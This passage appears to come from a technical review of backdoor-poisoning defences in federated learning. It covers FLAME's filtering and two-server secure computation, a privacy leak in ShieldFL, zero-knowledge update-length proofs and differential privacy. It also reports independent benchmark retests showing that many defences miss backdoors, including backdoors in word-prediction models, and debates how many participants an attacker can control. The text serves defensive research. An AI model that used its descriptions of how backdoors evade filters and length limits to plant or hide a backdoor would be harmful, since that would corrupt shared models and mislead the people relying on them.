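|---|---|---|---|
| Main-task accuracy, no attack | 22.7% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Backdoor accuracy, no defence | 100% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Backdoor accuracy, clipping and noise alone | 14.0% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Main-task accuracy, clipping and noise alone | 18.9% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main-task accuracy, FLAME | 22.3% | 91.9% | 99.8% |

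FLAME also reduced the backdoor accuracy of an attack that divides a pixel pattern among several participants from 93.8% to 3.2%.

The filter itself is much less precise than these results suggest. In the word-prediction test, it removed all 10 malicious models in a round of 100, but also about 35 of the 90 honest ones. (The paper's "true positive rate" of 22% is the share of removed models that were malicious, but the term usually means the share of malicious models that were caught.) On CIFAR-10, 14% of the models it accepted were malicious, and FLAME's later steps had to deal with them.

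In one adaptive attack, the attacker controlled 80 of 200 participants and gave each a different share of backdoor data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated malicious models from honest ones. The filter then did worse than no filter, since about two thirds of the models it accepted were malicious, compared with 40% of those submitted. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone, and adding the later steps, clipping and noise, reduced it to zero.

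As with DeepSight, the attacker must choose between a conspicuous backdoor and a weak one. FLAME could still miss a backdoor that needs only a small update in a common direction, especially if honest training does little to counteract it.

### Splitting the work between two servers

In the private version of FLAME, two servers run the defence together using secure two-party computation, so neither can read any participant's model. As in the two-server version of *FLShield*, each participant splits every weight into two random-looking parts, one for each server. A weight of 7 might become 58 and −51. Either number alone could belong to any weight, so neither server can recover the weight unless they combine their parts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that two competing companies could operate the servers.

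The servers can add hidden numbers without any communication, because each simply adds its own parts. To multiply two hidden numbers x and y, they need help from two random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, which they also hold only in split form. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These look random, since a and b are random. The product is then

xy = c + db + ea + de

Both servers know d and e, so each can calculate its part of xy from its parts of a, b and c. If x = 3, y = 5, a = 10 and b = 2, then c = 20, d = −7 and e = 3, so xy = c + db + ea + de = 20 − 14 + 30 − 21 = 15.

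The random numbers must be new each time. If the servers hid two participants' weights with the same a, they could subtract one revealed value from the other and learn exactly how much the weights differ.

Comparisons, divisions and square roots need another technique, garbled circuits. One server translates the calculation into a network of simple logic gates and scrambles it, and the other runs the scrambled version without learning any of the values inside. Garbled circuits are slow, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that groups points within a fixed distance of each other. The servers try different distances until one cluster contains just over half of the participants.

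With 100 participants, the private version therefore always accepts 51 and rejects 49, even if all of them are honest. In the word-prediction test, it rejected about 39 of the 90 honest participants, compared with 35 for the original. Main-task accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the private version removed every malicious model, which the original did not.

Both servers learn which participants they rejected and a little about how the search for the right distance went. One of them also sees the average before adding noise to it, so the noise doesn't protect participants from that server. The design assumes that both servers follow the protocol and never share their parts.

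### Six hours for one round

The table gives the servers' running time for one round with 100 participants, on two machines with a fast connection between them.

| Task | Weights | One server that sees everything | Two servers, hidden updates | Data exchanged by the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.5 million | 2 seconds | 15 minutes | 341 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 9 seconds | 43 minutes | 756 GB |
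| Word prediction | 20 million | 4 minutes | 6.1 hours | 10,237 GB |

For word prediction, computing the cosine distances takes 93% of the time. The 100 participants form 4,950 pairs, and each pair requires one multiplication for each of the 20 million weights, for a total of 99 billion multiplications. Participants have less to do, but they still send and receive three times as much data as usual.

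Nguyen and colleagues consider six hours per round acceptable, because phones are often offline and rounds involve waiting anyway. But they trained this word predictor for 5,000 rounds, which would take about three and a half years at that speed. An operator could use ordinary secure aggregation for most of the training and run FLAME only in the last 100 rounds, because backdoors planted then last longest. Those 100 rounds would take less than four weeks, but backdoors from earlier rounds might survive. Five or ten hospitals training a small model would need much less time per round. With ten participants, a CIFAR-10 round took a little over two minutes.

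*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, presents a version of FLAME that also protects participants against servers that break the rules. A round with 50 participants and 100,000 weights took 55 seconds on a single laptop, not counting work the servers can do in advance. Comparing pairs again took most of the time. On the same laptop with 40 participants, AlphaFL, a two-server system that checks only the size of updates, took 8.8 seconds, compared with 38.7 for FLAME.

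### A defence that gave the updates away

Secure computation protects updates only if every step is secure, and several published defences have had insecure steps. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, examined ShieldFL, a two-server design from 2022. Its participants encrypt their gradients so that the servers can decrypt them only by working together. The first server finds the gradient least similar to the previous round's combined gradient and treats it as an example of a malicious one. It then gives the other participants less weight the more closely their gradients resemble that example.

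The leak is in how the servers measure similarity. Let x be one entry of a participant's gradient and y the matching entry of the previous combined gradient. The first server adds the same random number r to both while they are encrypted. The second server helps decrypt the results and sees x + r and y + r. It can't read x or y, but it can subtract one sum from the other, which cancels r and leaves x − y.

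Suppose a participant's entry is x = 0.8, the combined entry is y = 0.3, and r = 41.2 is added to both. The second server receives 42.0 and 41.5, and can subtract them to find that the participant's entry is 0.5 above the combined one. It can do the same for every entry and every participant, so if it also obtains the combined gradient, it can compute every participant's gradient.

The second server can easily find y, because every participant receives the combined gradient to update its model. Wu and colleagues point out that the server could register as a participant, and argue that it would still be following the protocol. Even if registering counts as cheating, a single participant who passed y to the server would have the same effect. The server could then read everyone's gradients and use them to try to infer labels or reconstruct examples.

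Using a different random number for x and y would stop the leak, but ShieldFL would then calculate the wrong similarity. Wu and colleagues instead use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The first server multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds a new random number to each product. The second server decrypts the results, adds them up and returns the total, and the first server subtracts the random numbers from it.

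For example, the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have the products 0.48 and 0.48. With random numbers 5 and −2, the second server sees only the masked products, 5.48 and −1.52, and returns their sum, 3.96. The first server subtracts 3, the sum of the random numbers, and gets the correct similarity of 0.96.

The servers exchange messages twice per comparison instead of four times. Wu and colleagues estimate the other savings by counting operations, without measuring running times. They also prove that the gradients stay confidential if the servers don't collude. Their analysis doesn't establish how many backdoors the rule stops. A weakness of the rule is that the least similar gradient may come from an honest participant with unusual data.

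Researchers had already found leaks in two other two-server defences, PEFL and LSFL. Wu and colleagues attribute such leaks to these schemes comparing every participant with the same reference. They did not examine FLAME, but this leak should not arise there because its standard protocols use new random numbers for each multiplication. Anyone who designs a faster protocol has to prove that it is equally safe.

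### Proving that an update is short enough

Participants can avoid relying on two separate servers by checking their own updates and proving the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest participant can always produce a valid proof, and there is practically no chance of proving a false statement.

The simplest useful rule limits the length of an update. Suppose an update changes three weights by 3, −1 and 2 thousandths, and the server allows a length of at most 4 thousandths. Measured in thousandths, the rule is

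3² + (−1)² + 2² ≤ 4²

The update's squared length is 14 and the limit is 16, so the participant has 2 to spare. It first sends a commitment to each number, a sealed version that nobody can read and that the participant can't change later. It then has to prove that the spare amount isn't negative. One way is to write the amount in binary, here as 0010, commit to each digit, and prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they give the right amount. An update of 3, −3 and 2 has a squared length of 22, which makes the spare amount −6. No four digits can represent that amount, because four binary digits cover only the numbers from 0 to 15.

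The server learns that the update is within the limit, but not its exact length or its direction. It can then use secure aggregation to add up the updates that have valid proofs.

RoFL, an early design of this kind, limits both the length of an update and the largest change to any single weight, according to *No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). EIFFeL (Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) also aims to ensure the integrity of updates with a single server. Wu and colleagues class it with methods based on secure computation among several parties.

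A length limit works against backdoors because averaging divides each participant's influence. If m participants take part in a round, k of them are malicious and no update is longer than S, the attackers can move the average by at most

kS/m

With one attacker among 100 participants, that is a hundredth of S. To replace the global model with a backdoored one, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, the attacker would have to scale up the malicious update about a hundredfold and could then no longer prove that it is short enough.

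But the limit doesn't test what an update does. A malicious update of length 3.9 passes, and a participant with an honest update of length 4.1 has to shrink it to pass. An attacker can also train the malicious model to stay within the limit. Small changes in the same direction add up, so an attacker who takes part in 50 rounds could move the model by up to half of S if honest training didn't counteract the changes. Honest training hardly counteracts them when the trigger is rare.

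Choosing the limit is difficult too. The median worked well in FLAME's tests, but a participant can't prove that its update is shorter than the median without knowing the other updates. The server therefore has to choose and publish a limit in advance, perhaps from what it learned in earlier rounds.

### Proofs about direction

*No Vandalism* extends this approach to stop attackers who keep their updates small. Xing and colleagues check both the size and the direction of a model layer by layer, since a backdoor may be concentrated in a few layers. Each participant compares its model with the previous global model, which is public, and sends a zero-knowledge proof that its model passes the checks. The server doesn't need clean data or a second server.

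NoV also identifies participants who sabotage the aggregation, for instance by sending inconsistent messages. RoFL can detect this sabotage but can't identify who did it, so the round has to start again. NoV divides each secret among the participants so that any t of them can recover it, but up to t − 1 malicious participants working together can't learn anyone else's model. Participants can also check that their parts of a secret are consistent.

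Xing and colleagues tested NoV on two well-known datasets and report better protection than related systems at a reasonable computation time. The rule is still based on a model's position relative to the last global model, so a backdoor that changes every layer by a normal amount in a plausible direction would satisfy it. The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives some reason to expect that such backdoors exist. NoV also assumes that the server doesn't collude with any participant.

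*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses functional encryption, in which a key reveals one particular function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Each participant encrypts its model and contributes part of a key. The combined key lets a single server calculate a weighted sum of the models, but not read any one of them. Participants also prove that they encrypted their models correctly, supplied a genuine part of the key and followed the rule for calculating their weight in the sum.

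Unlike NoV, this design requires the server to have a small clean dataset, an assumption that Dao and colleagues reject. At least two participants must be honest, since a sum doesn't protect one participant if all the others collude. Participants must also do extra work in every round to produce the encrypted model, the key part and the proofs. The method adds no noise, so accuracy shouldn't drop when nobody attacks.

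VFEFL also shows how the need for fast proofs limits the choice of defence. Cai and colleagues found existing rules for combining models either too weak against adaptive attackers or too complicated for fast zero-knowledge proofs. They designed a new rule that is easier to prove, aimed at random updates, wrongly labelled data and an adaptive attack. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be a harder test for such a rule than random updates.

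### Limiting everyone's influence

A server can also protect the model without deciding who is malicious. It limits the length of every update and adds enough noise to drown out any single contribution. Participant-level differential privacy makes this precise. Let M be the training procedure, including its random noise, and let P and P' be two groups that differ in only one participant. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

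Pr[M(P) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(P') ∈ A] + δ

for any such groups and any set A of possible models. A small ε means that one participant can hardly change the probability of any outcome.

The definition is usually applied to privacy, but A can also be the set of models with a certain backdoor. Suppose a model trained without the attacker has a 1% chance of having the backdoor by accident. If ε is 1 and δ is tiny, the attacker can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, whatever the malicious update looks like. With ten attackers, e^ε becomes e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee is worthless. To limit ten attackers to the same 2.7%, the system would need an ε of about 0.1, and so ten times as much noise.

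How much this hurts depends on the number of participants. For a single round, the standard formula requires noise in the sum of the updates with a standard deviation of

(S/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

for each weight. If ε is 1 and δ is one in 100,000, that is about 4.8S. Dividing by the number of participants gives the noise in the average, which is 0.0005S per weight for 10,000 phones but almost S per weight for five hospitals. Since S limits the length of a whole update, the noise would completely bury what the hospitals had learned. Training for many rounds requires even more noise.

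Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping and noise alone lowered main-task accuracy by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 18 in malware detection.

FLAME uses much less noise because it filters updates before adding noise. Nguyen and colleagues derive the noise level from the same formula, but with values of ε between 395 and 4,191. At those values e^ε is so large that the definition of differential privacy rules out practically nothing, for privacy or for backdoors. They also prove that enough noise removes a backdoor, but the proof covers only linear models. The case for FLAME's noise therefore depends on its experimental results.

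Noise works well with secure aggregation, since the server can add it to the sum. Clipping is harder to combine with secure aggregation, because participants have to shrink their own updates before the server adds them up, and a dishonest participant would skip that step. A zero-knowledge proof that each update is within the length limit solves this problem. The server could then limit everyone's influence without seeing individual updates or accusing anyone.

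If such a limit prevents any single participant from teaching the model a backdoor, it also prevents honest participants from teaching it anything that only they know. For example, if only one hospital treats a rare disease, that hospital would contribute almost nothing about the disease to the shared model.

### What the verdict reveals

Even if nobody can read the updates, the servers learn something about them from the result of a check. In FLAME, both servers learn who falls outside the majority cluster. If they reject an honest hospital's updates in most rounds, its patients probably differ from those elsewhere. A protocol could in principle hide the result too, but then nobody could exclude or question a participant who attacks repeatedly.

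Scores reveal more than verdicts. Yordanov considered a faster version of FLAME that shows the servers the length of every update and the cosine similarity of every pair. From these they can calculate the distance between any two updates:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos(u, v)

That is enough to draw a map of the participants and see which have similar data. A server working with one participant would know where that participant's update lies and could use it to learn more about the others. With 50 participants, revealing this reduced the running time only from 55 to 53 seconds, so Yordanov concluded it wasn't worth it. The repaired scheme of Wu and colleagues reveals similar information to one server, which sees scores for how closely each gradient resembles the previous combined gradient and the suspected malicious one.

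Computing time also limits which checks can run on hidden data. Comparing two updates takes one multiplication per weight, and these comparisons already take up most of FLAME's six hours. Inspecting hidden layers as CrowdGuard does would take at least 5,000 times as many multiplications as FLAME's comparisons. In CrowdGuard's main test, 20 participants each ran 20 models on 2,560 pictures, or about a million runs per round, and each run uses almost every weight at least once. FLAME would need only 190 comparisons for the same participants. Inspecting hidden layers would also require garbled circuits, which are slow, for the steps between layers.

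FeRA would be more feasible because it needs only 64 pictures. Checking ten models would take 640 runs, compared with 45 comparisons in FLAME. But an image classifier applies each filter at many positions in a picture, so the true difference in computation is much greater than 640 to 45. For now, enclaves are the more practical way to inspect hidden layers privately.

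## How the defences fare in independent tests

In the main tests in their original papers, DeepSight, FLAME and CrowdGuard reduced backdoor accuracy to zero, and BaFFLe detected every attack with its best settings. Other researchers have retested some defences and got much worse results. These findings also conflict with one another, because small choices in an experiment can determine whether a defence appears to work.

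### What makes a test fair

*The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences for machine learning in general. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Fewer than half reported main-task accuracy, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model that hasn't been attacked. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small, easy datasets.

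In a fair comparison, researchers test every defence with the same division of data and the same attackers, at least one of whom knows the defence. They choose thresholds before seeing the attacks used for scoring, as an operator would have to. BaFFLe's look-back window of 20 does not meet this condition. The researchers also report backdoor accuracy together with main-task accuracy and the share of honest participants excluded, since a server that rejected every update would stop every backdoor.

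Programming errors can distort the results too. Dao and colleagues, who built the BackFed test suite, found that a faulty copy of DeepSight in the code for one published attack made the defence look worse at detecting malicious updates. Another attack became much weaker once they corrected the range of its pixel values. Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, object that researchers typically test each defence on its own against only a few attacks. Their suite, FLPoison, includes 15 attacks and 17 defences.

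### Different defences stop different attacks

Dao and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. The server picked 10 participants at random each round. The data were moderately uneven (α = 0.5), and the server had no clean data. In the repeated attack, which ran for 300 rounds, malicious participants attacked whenever the server picked them. In the one-round attack, they all submitted scaled-up updates in the same round.

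The table gives backdoor accuracy for several ways of combining updates.

| Rule | Repeated attack, pixel pattern | Repeated attack, rare inputs | One-round attack, pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 0.8% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 46.8% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% |

Krum did well against the repeated attack and badly against the one-round attack, while the trimmed mean did the reverse. Dao and colleagues explain that scaled-up malicious updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum may select one of them. The trimmed mean discards such extreme values but misses the small changes of a repeated attack. The pattern depends on the dataset. On handwritten characters, Krum stopped the one-round attack but left a backdoor accuracy of 96.5% for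 rare inputs.

A defence can fail briefly even when its average backdoor accuracy is low. Under the repeated pixel-pattern attack, Robust Learning Rate, a rule meant to reverse malicious changes, had an average backdoor accuracy of 11% over the last 30 rounds, but the accuracy peaked at 100%. An operator who released the model at that peak would have released it with a fully working backdoor.

Defences that try to identify malicious updates did little better. The next table covers the repeated pixel-pattern attack, which reached 58.2% backdoor accuracy with no defence.

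| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Rejected updates that were malicious | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% |

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum an unfair advantage by supplying the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would have.

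The other three did worse than chance. Rounds with at least one malicious participant had an average of about 1.5 malicious updates out of ten, so if the server had rejected updates at random, about 15% of the rejected ones would have been malicious. BackdoorIndicator caught two thirds of the malicious updates, or about one per such round. These made up 10.7% of its rejections, so it must have rejected about nine of the ten updates. Li and colleagues also found that the method can exclude honest participants. Rejecting so many updates may explain why backdoor accuracy was higher than with no defence, since few honest updates remain to dilute a malicious one that gets through.

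One attack, which adapts its trigger to the model, reached 100% backdoor accuracy against every defence in these tests except Robust Learning Rate, which held it to 61%. Its trigger worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so even perfect inspection of updates could not have stopped it completely. Three of the researchers behind BackFed had helped design this attack.

### The case for combining defences

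If defences have different weaknesses, a server can try to combine them so that each covers for another. Fenaux and colleagues propose a theory of which ones to combine in *Hammer and Anvil*. It describes an attack by a single number

δ = ‖average honest update − average malicious update‖

where both averages are the expected ones. Filters and length limits work against attacks with a large δ, above some value δ₁. Removal methods, such as briefly retraining the global model on clean data, work against attacks with a small δ, below some value δ₂, because these leave only a weak backdoor. If a filter catches everything above 5 and retraining erases everything below 3, an attacker can succeed with a δ of 4. There is no such gap if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this.

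On this view, adding a second filter helps little, since neither filter catches small changes. FLAME would have the same flaw, because its filter, clipping and noise still allow small changes by several attackers working together.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and an attacker who sees all the honest updates before sending any. The table shows how many malicious participants it took to defeat each defence alone, and what happened when retraining on 2,000 clean images was added. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three measures of distance between models.

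| Defence | Malicious participants needed to defeat it alone | Malicious participants needed after adding retraining | Backdoor accuracy after adding retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median-of-Means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

With eight malicious participants, backdoor accuracy was at least 98% for every defence used alone, including retraining. Three of the combinations did much better, and they also remained effective on uneven data and on MNIST.

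Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations "undefeated", but their threshold for defeat is 50% backdoor accuracy. Across all their tests with this attacker, backdoor accuracy under the three combinations was between 12% and 38%. A backdoor that works on one picture in three may be enough for an attacker, particularly one who can try again. Main-task accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for a plain average.

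The evidence for combining defences is also less independent than the evidence against the individual defences, because Fenaux and colleagues designed the combinations themselves. They reused their attacks on the filters, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with retraining. This justifies reusing the attacks only if they are the best ones on the filters. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on six other defences, including AlignIns, but did not run them. Retraining also needs clean data at the server, which Dao and colleagues rule out.

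### How the set-up changes the conclusion

FLAME caught 11.5% of malicious updates in the BackFed test, but *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports that it caught 78%. Backdoor accuracy with FLAME was 84% in the first test and 28% in the second. Both tests planted a pixel pattern in the same type of network, using CIFAR-10, 100 participants, ten picked per round, and equally uneven data. They differed in the number of malicious participants, how those participants trained, and the length of the attack, and nobody has established which of these differences mattered.

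Lian and colleagues also show how easily errors can enter these tests. Their first program passed certain internal statistics of the network through the defences, which spoiled the CIFAR-10 results. They corrected the program and repeated all the CIFAR-10 runs.

Their main subject is an attack that splits a trigger among several participants, each of whom trains on one piece. Researchers have long believed that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger and harder to detect, and they often use the attack to test defences. However, the original experiment compared four attackers, each with one piece, against a single attacker with the whole trigger, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split.

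Lian and colleagues added the missing comparison, in which four attackers each have the whole trigger, and did 875 training runs in total. Going from one attacker to several raised backdoor accuracy by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. So most of the supposed benefit of splitting comes from having more attackers.

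Lian and colleagues compared a whole trigger with a split one and found that the result depended on tuning. When both versions used the amount of training that suited the whole trigger, the split trigger did up to 56 points worse on small networks. When each version used its own best amount, the split trigger did slightly better. Tuning a new defence carefully while running its rivals with standard settings can create the same kind of false difference.

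The study also found that models trained on a split trigger often respond to a single piece of it. For a typical model, the best piece alone worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore disable the whole trigger and leave a piece working. None of the 15 defence papers that Lian and colleagues checked, including those on FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator, had tested for this. In their own tests of three repair methods, however, no model kept responding to a piece after it stopped responding to the whole trigger.

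### What knowing the trigger is worth

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) investigated what produces good results in defences that compare each participant's model or update with a reference the server trains on its own clean data. The task was to recognise attacks in network traffic, and the backdoor made the model classify them as harmless. Usually, two of the ten participants were malicious.

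Tusar and Sazid list several shortcuts that can make such a defence look better than it is, some of which they had taken in an earlier version of their own work:

- scaling the data with statistics that include the test set;
- taking the server's clean data from the participants;
- reporting a single training run;
- giving the defence the attacker's exact trigger.

They removed all of these and ran every test six times with different random seeds. They compared their own method, RepGuard, with FLTrust, which measures how well each update's direction agrees with the reference. RepGuard scores each model on its hidden-layer outputs, its final outputs and its accuracy on clean data, so it combines process analysis with effect validation.

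Against a weak trigger, which changed the traffic measurements only slightly, backdoor accuracy was 40% without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. When the change was at least four times as large, backdoor accuracy was close to 100% with either defence or none. With the strongest trigger, neither method helped on two of the three datasets. On the third, both reduced backdoor accuracy from almost 100% to a little under 60%, and one version of RepGuard reduced it to 40%.

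Tusar and Sazid then gave RepGuard the trigger, so that it could test each model on trigger inputs. At a moderate trigger strength, backdoor accuracy fell from 49% to 12%, with no loss on the main task. They conclude that earlier near-zero results for this group of defences depended on knowing the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have.

Adding more runs also changed the results. On very uneven data, RepGuard's average backdoor accuracy was 36% after three runs and 48% after six. On one dataset, RepGuard appeared to have a large and statistically significant advantage over FLTrust after three runs, but the advantage disappeared after six. Many papers on defences report fewer than six runs.

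The noise that protects individual training records didn't stop the backdoor either. Backdoor accuracy was 73% even with a strong privacy guarantee (ε of about 0.3). The guarantee covers only single records, and limiting a backdoor would require one that covers everything a participant contributes.

The study has its own limits, since it used one small network and one type of trigger, and RepGuard is the researchers' own method. They also tried to rebuild a rival defence from its published description. Their version did no better than having no defence, but they draw no conclusion about the original because its code is not public.

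### Effect validation and process analysis side by side

BackFed offers the clearest direct comparison between the two families, with BackdoorIndicator representing effect validation. BackdoorIndicator did far worse than Multi-Krum against the repeated pixel-pattern attack. Against another attack that adapts its trigger, backdoor accuracy was 17% with BackdoorIndicator, 61% with Multi-Krum and 97% or more with DeepSight and FLAME. But BackdoorIndicator's figures again imply that it rejected nearly all the updates, including honest ones, in rounds with a malicious participant.

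None of these four studies tested a defence in which participants validate models, so BaFFLe, FLShield and CrowdGuard are all missing. The main comparison in *FLAME* (2021) doesn't include them either, since its six rival defences all run on the server. The best evidence that CrowdGuard's inspection of hidden layers is better than BaFFLe's check of predictions therefore still comes from CrowdGuard's designers. The only retest of FLShield is by Abacha and colleagues, who were promoting their own method.

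The four studies also don't measure how much each check reveals to the server about honest participants, so they can't show whether a more revealing check detects enough extra backdoors to justify the loss of privacy.

### How many participants an attacker can control

In most of these tests, between 4% and 40% of the participants were malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such percentages are unrealistic for phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them. They consider at most 0.1% plausible for an attacker who only falsifies training data, and at most 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and manipulates updates directly.

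Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a price of $25 per phone, so the phones alone would cost an attacker $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which operates Gboard.

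In their experiments, manipulated updates from 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9% with plain averaging. With simple defences, such as a limit on the length of each update, even manipulated updates from 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. But these attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show that these defences would stop a backdoor.

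Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one well-timed contribution can be enough for an attack. Their word-prediction attack also used only about 0.01% of the participants, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept. However, the attacker had to scale up the update, which a length limit can counter. In the BackFed test on CIFAR-10, such a limit reduced the one-round attack's success rate from 99% to zero. It did little against the repeated attack, but that attack used 10% of the participants.

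Such a limit helps only if operators use it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found built-in protection against poisoning in only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they list. They still mostly agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues. When they retested published attacks under more realistic conditions, several lost much of their effect or visibly damaged the main task, and results varied more between datasets.

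They argue in part that if the server picks 10% of participants per round, a given participant has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. That is correct for one participant, but an attacker who controls ten of 100 participants will have at least one of them picked in each of five successive rounds about 13% of the time. Over hundreds of rounds, this is almost certain to happen.

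Two other recent studies, by contrast, report successful attacks by very few participants. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) report that a coordinated attack by 0.5% of participants got past defences and planted a backdoor in the models of 15% of honest participants. Backdoor accuracy in that group was above 70%, which an average over all participants could hide. *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor planted by a single participant whom the server rarely picks. However, the 0.5% in the first study is still five times the higher limit of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and each study tests its own attack.

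The cost estimate is also open to question, since an attacker might register fake participants instead of breaking into real phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake participant at one dollar. In a system with 3,400 honest participants, 850 fake ones would make up 20% of the total and cost $850. Their attack, again untargeted, lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with a length limit in place. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can keep fake accounts out, so the realistic share of malicious participants depends on how well an operator checks who joins.

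The newer studies therefore don't settle the question for phones. For small groups of organisations, the percentages are a poor guide, because one dishonest hospital among five is 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such groups, because participants are bound by contract and their software is professionally maintained. Their experiments did not test this judgement about motives and security practices.
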